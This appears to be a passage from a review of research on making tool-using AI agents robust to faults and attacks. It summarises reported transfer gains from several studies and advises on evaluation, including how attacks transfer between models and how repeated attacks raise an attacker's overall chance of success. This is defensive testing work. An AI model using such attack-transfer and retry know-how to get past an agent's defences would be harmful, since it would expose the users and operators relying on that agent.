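The evidence of transfer to accidental faults is positive but modest. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3B model with altered questions and tool lists, then tested it on tools with misleading names, costs or response times, which it had not seen in training. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean data and 30.3% when the training data also included misleading tools. The other alterations alone therefore produced a little over a third of the gain achieved when misleading tools were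 included. Zhou and colleagues' earlier result for runtime errors, also absent from training, was a similar partial improvement.

Transfer to new domains was even smaller. The 4B model in *Bench2Robust* was trained to recover from faults in retail tasks. Without the added advice, its success rate with faults present rose by 2.7 points in airline tasks and 1.5 points on a general function-calling test. The study reports no repeated runs for either result, so both gains could be due to chance.

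*PALADIN* claims much stronger transfer, but its results are hard to interpret. It trains models on more than 50,000 traces with errors and recoveries, and at run time it looks up the most similar of about 55 known errors and applies the matching remedy. Its figures for the 8B model on unfamiliar errors are the same as those for its main test, so they may not be separate evidence. Without the lookup, the 8B model recovered from 48.6% of failures, slightly less than the 49.2% for the version trained on ordinary ToolBench traces. The 12B and 14B models kept a clear advantage without the lookup.

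The amount of noise in training also matters. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, the best recipe mixed clean and noisy runs and gradually increased the difficulty. It raised the 8B model's success rate on noisy food-delivery tasks from 11.75% to 21.50%. When every training run was noisy, the success rate was 13.25%, lower than the 16.00% from training without noise.

A developer can test for transfer by leaving one kind of fault and one style of attack out of the training data. Attacks collected from a weak untuned model may be too easy for its tuned successor to resist. In the public competition, attacks that worked on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones, while attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

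The tester should also count how often at least one of several attacks succeeds, as *AgentDojo* allows, because a real attacker can try more than once. If each of ten attacks has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Attacks on the same model are rarely independent, so the tester has to run them all on each task to find the true figure.
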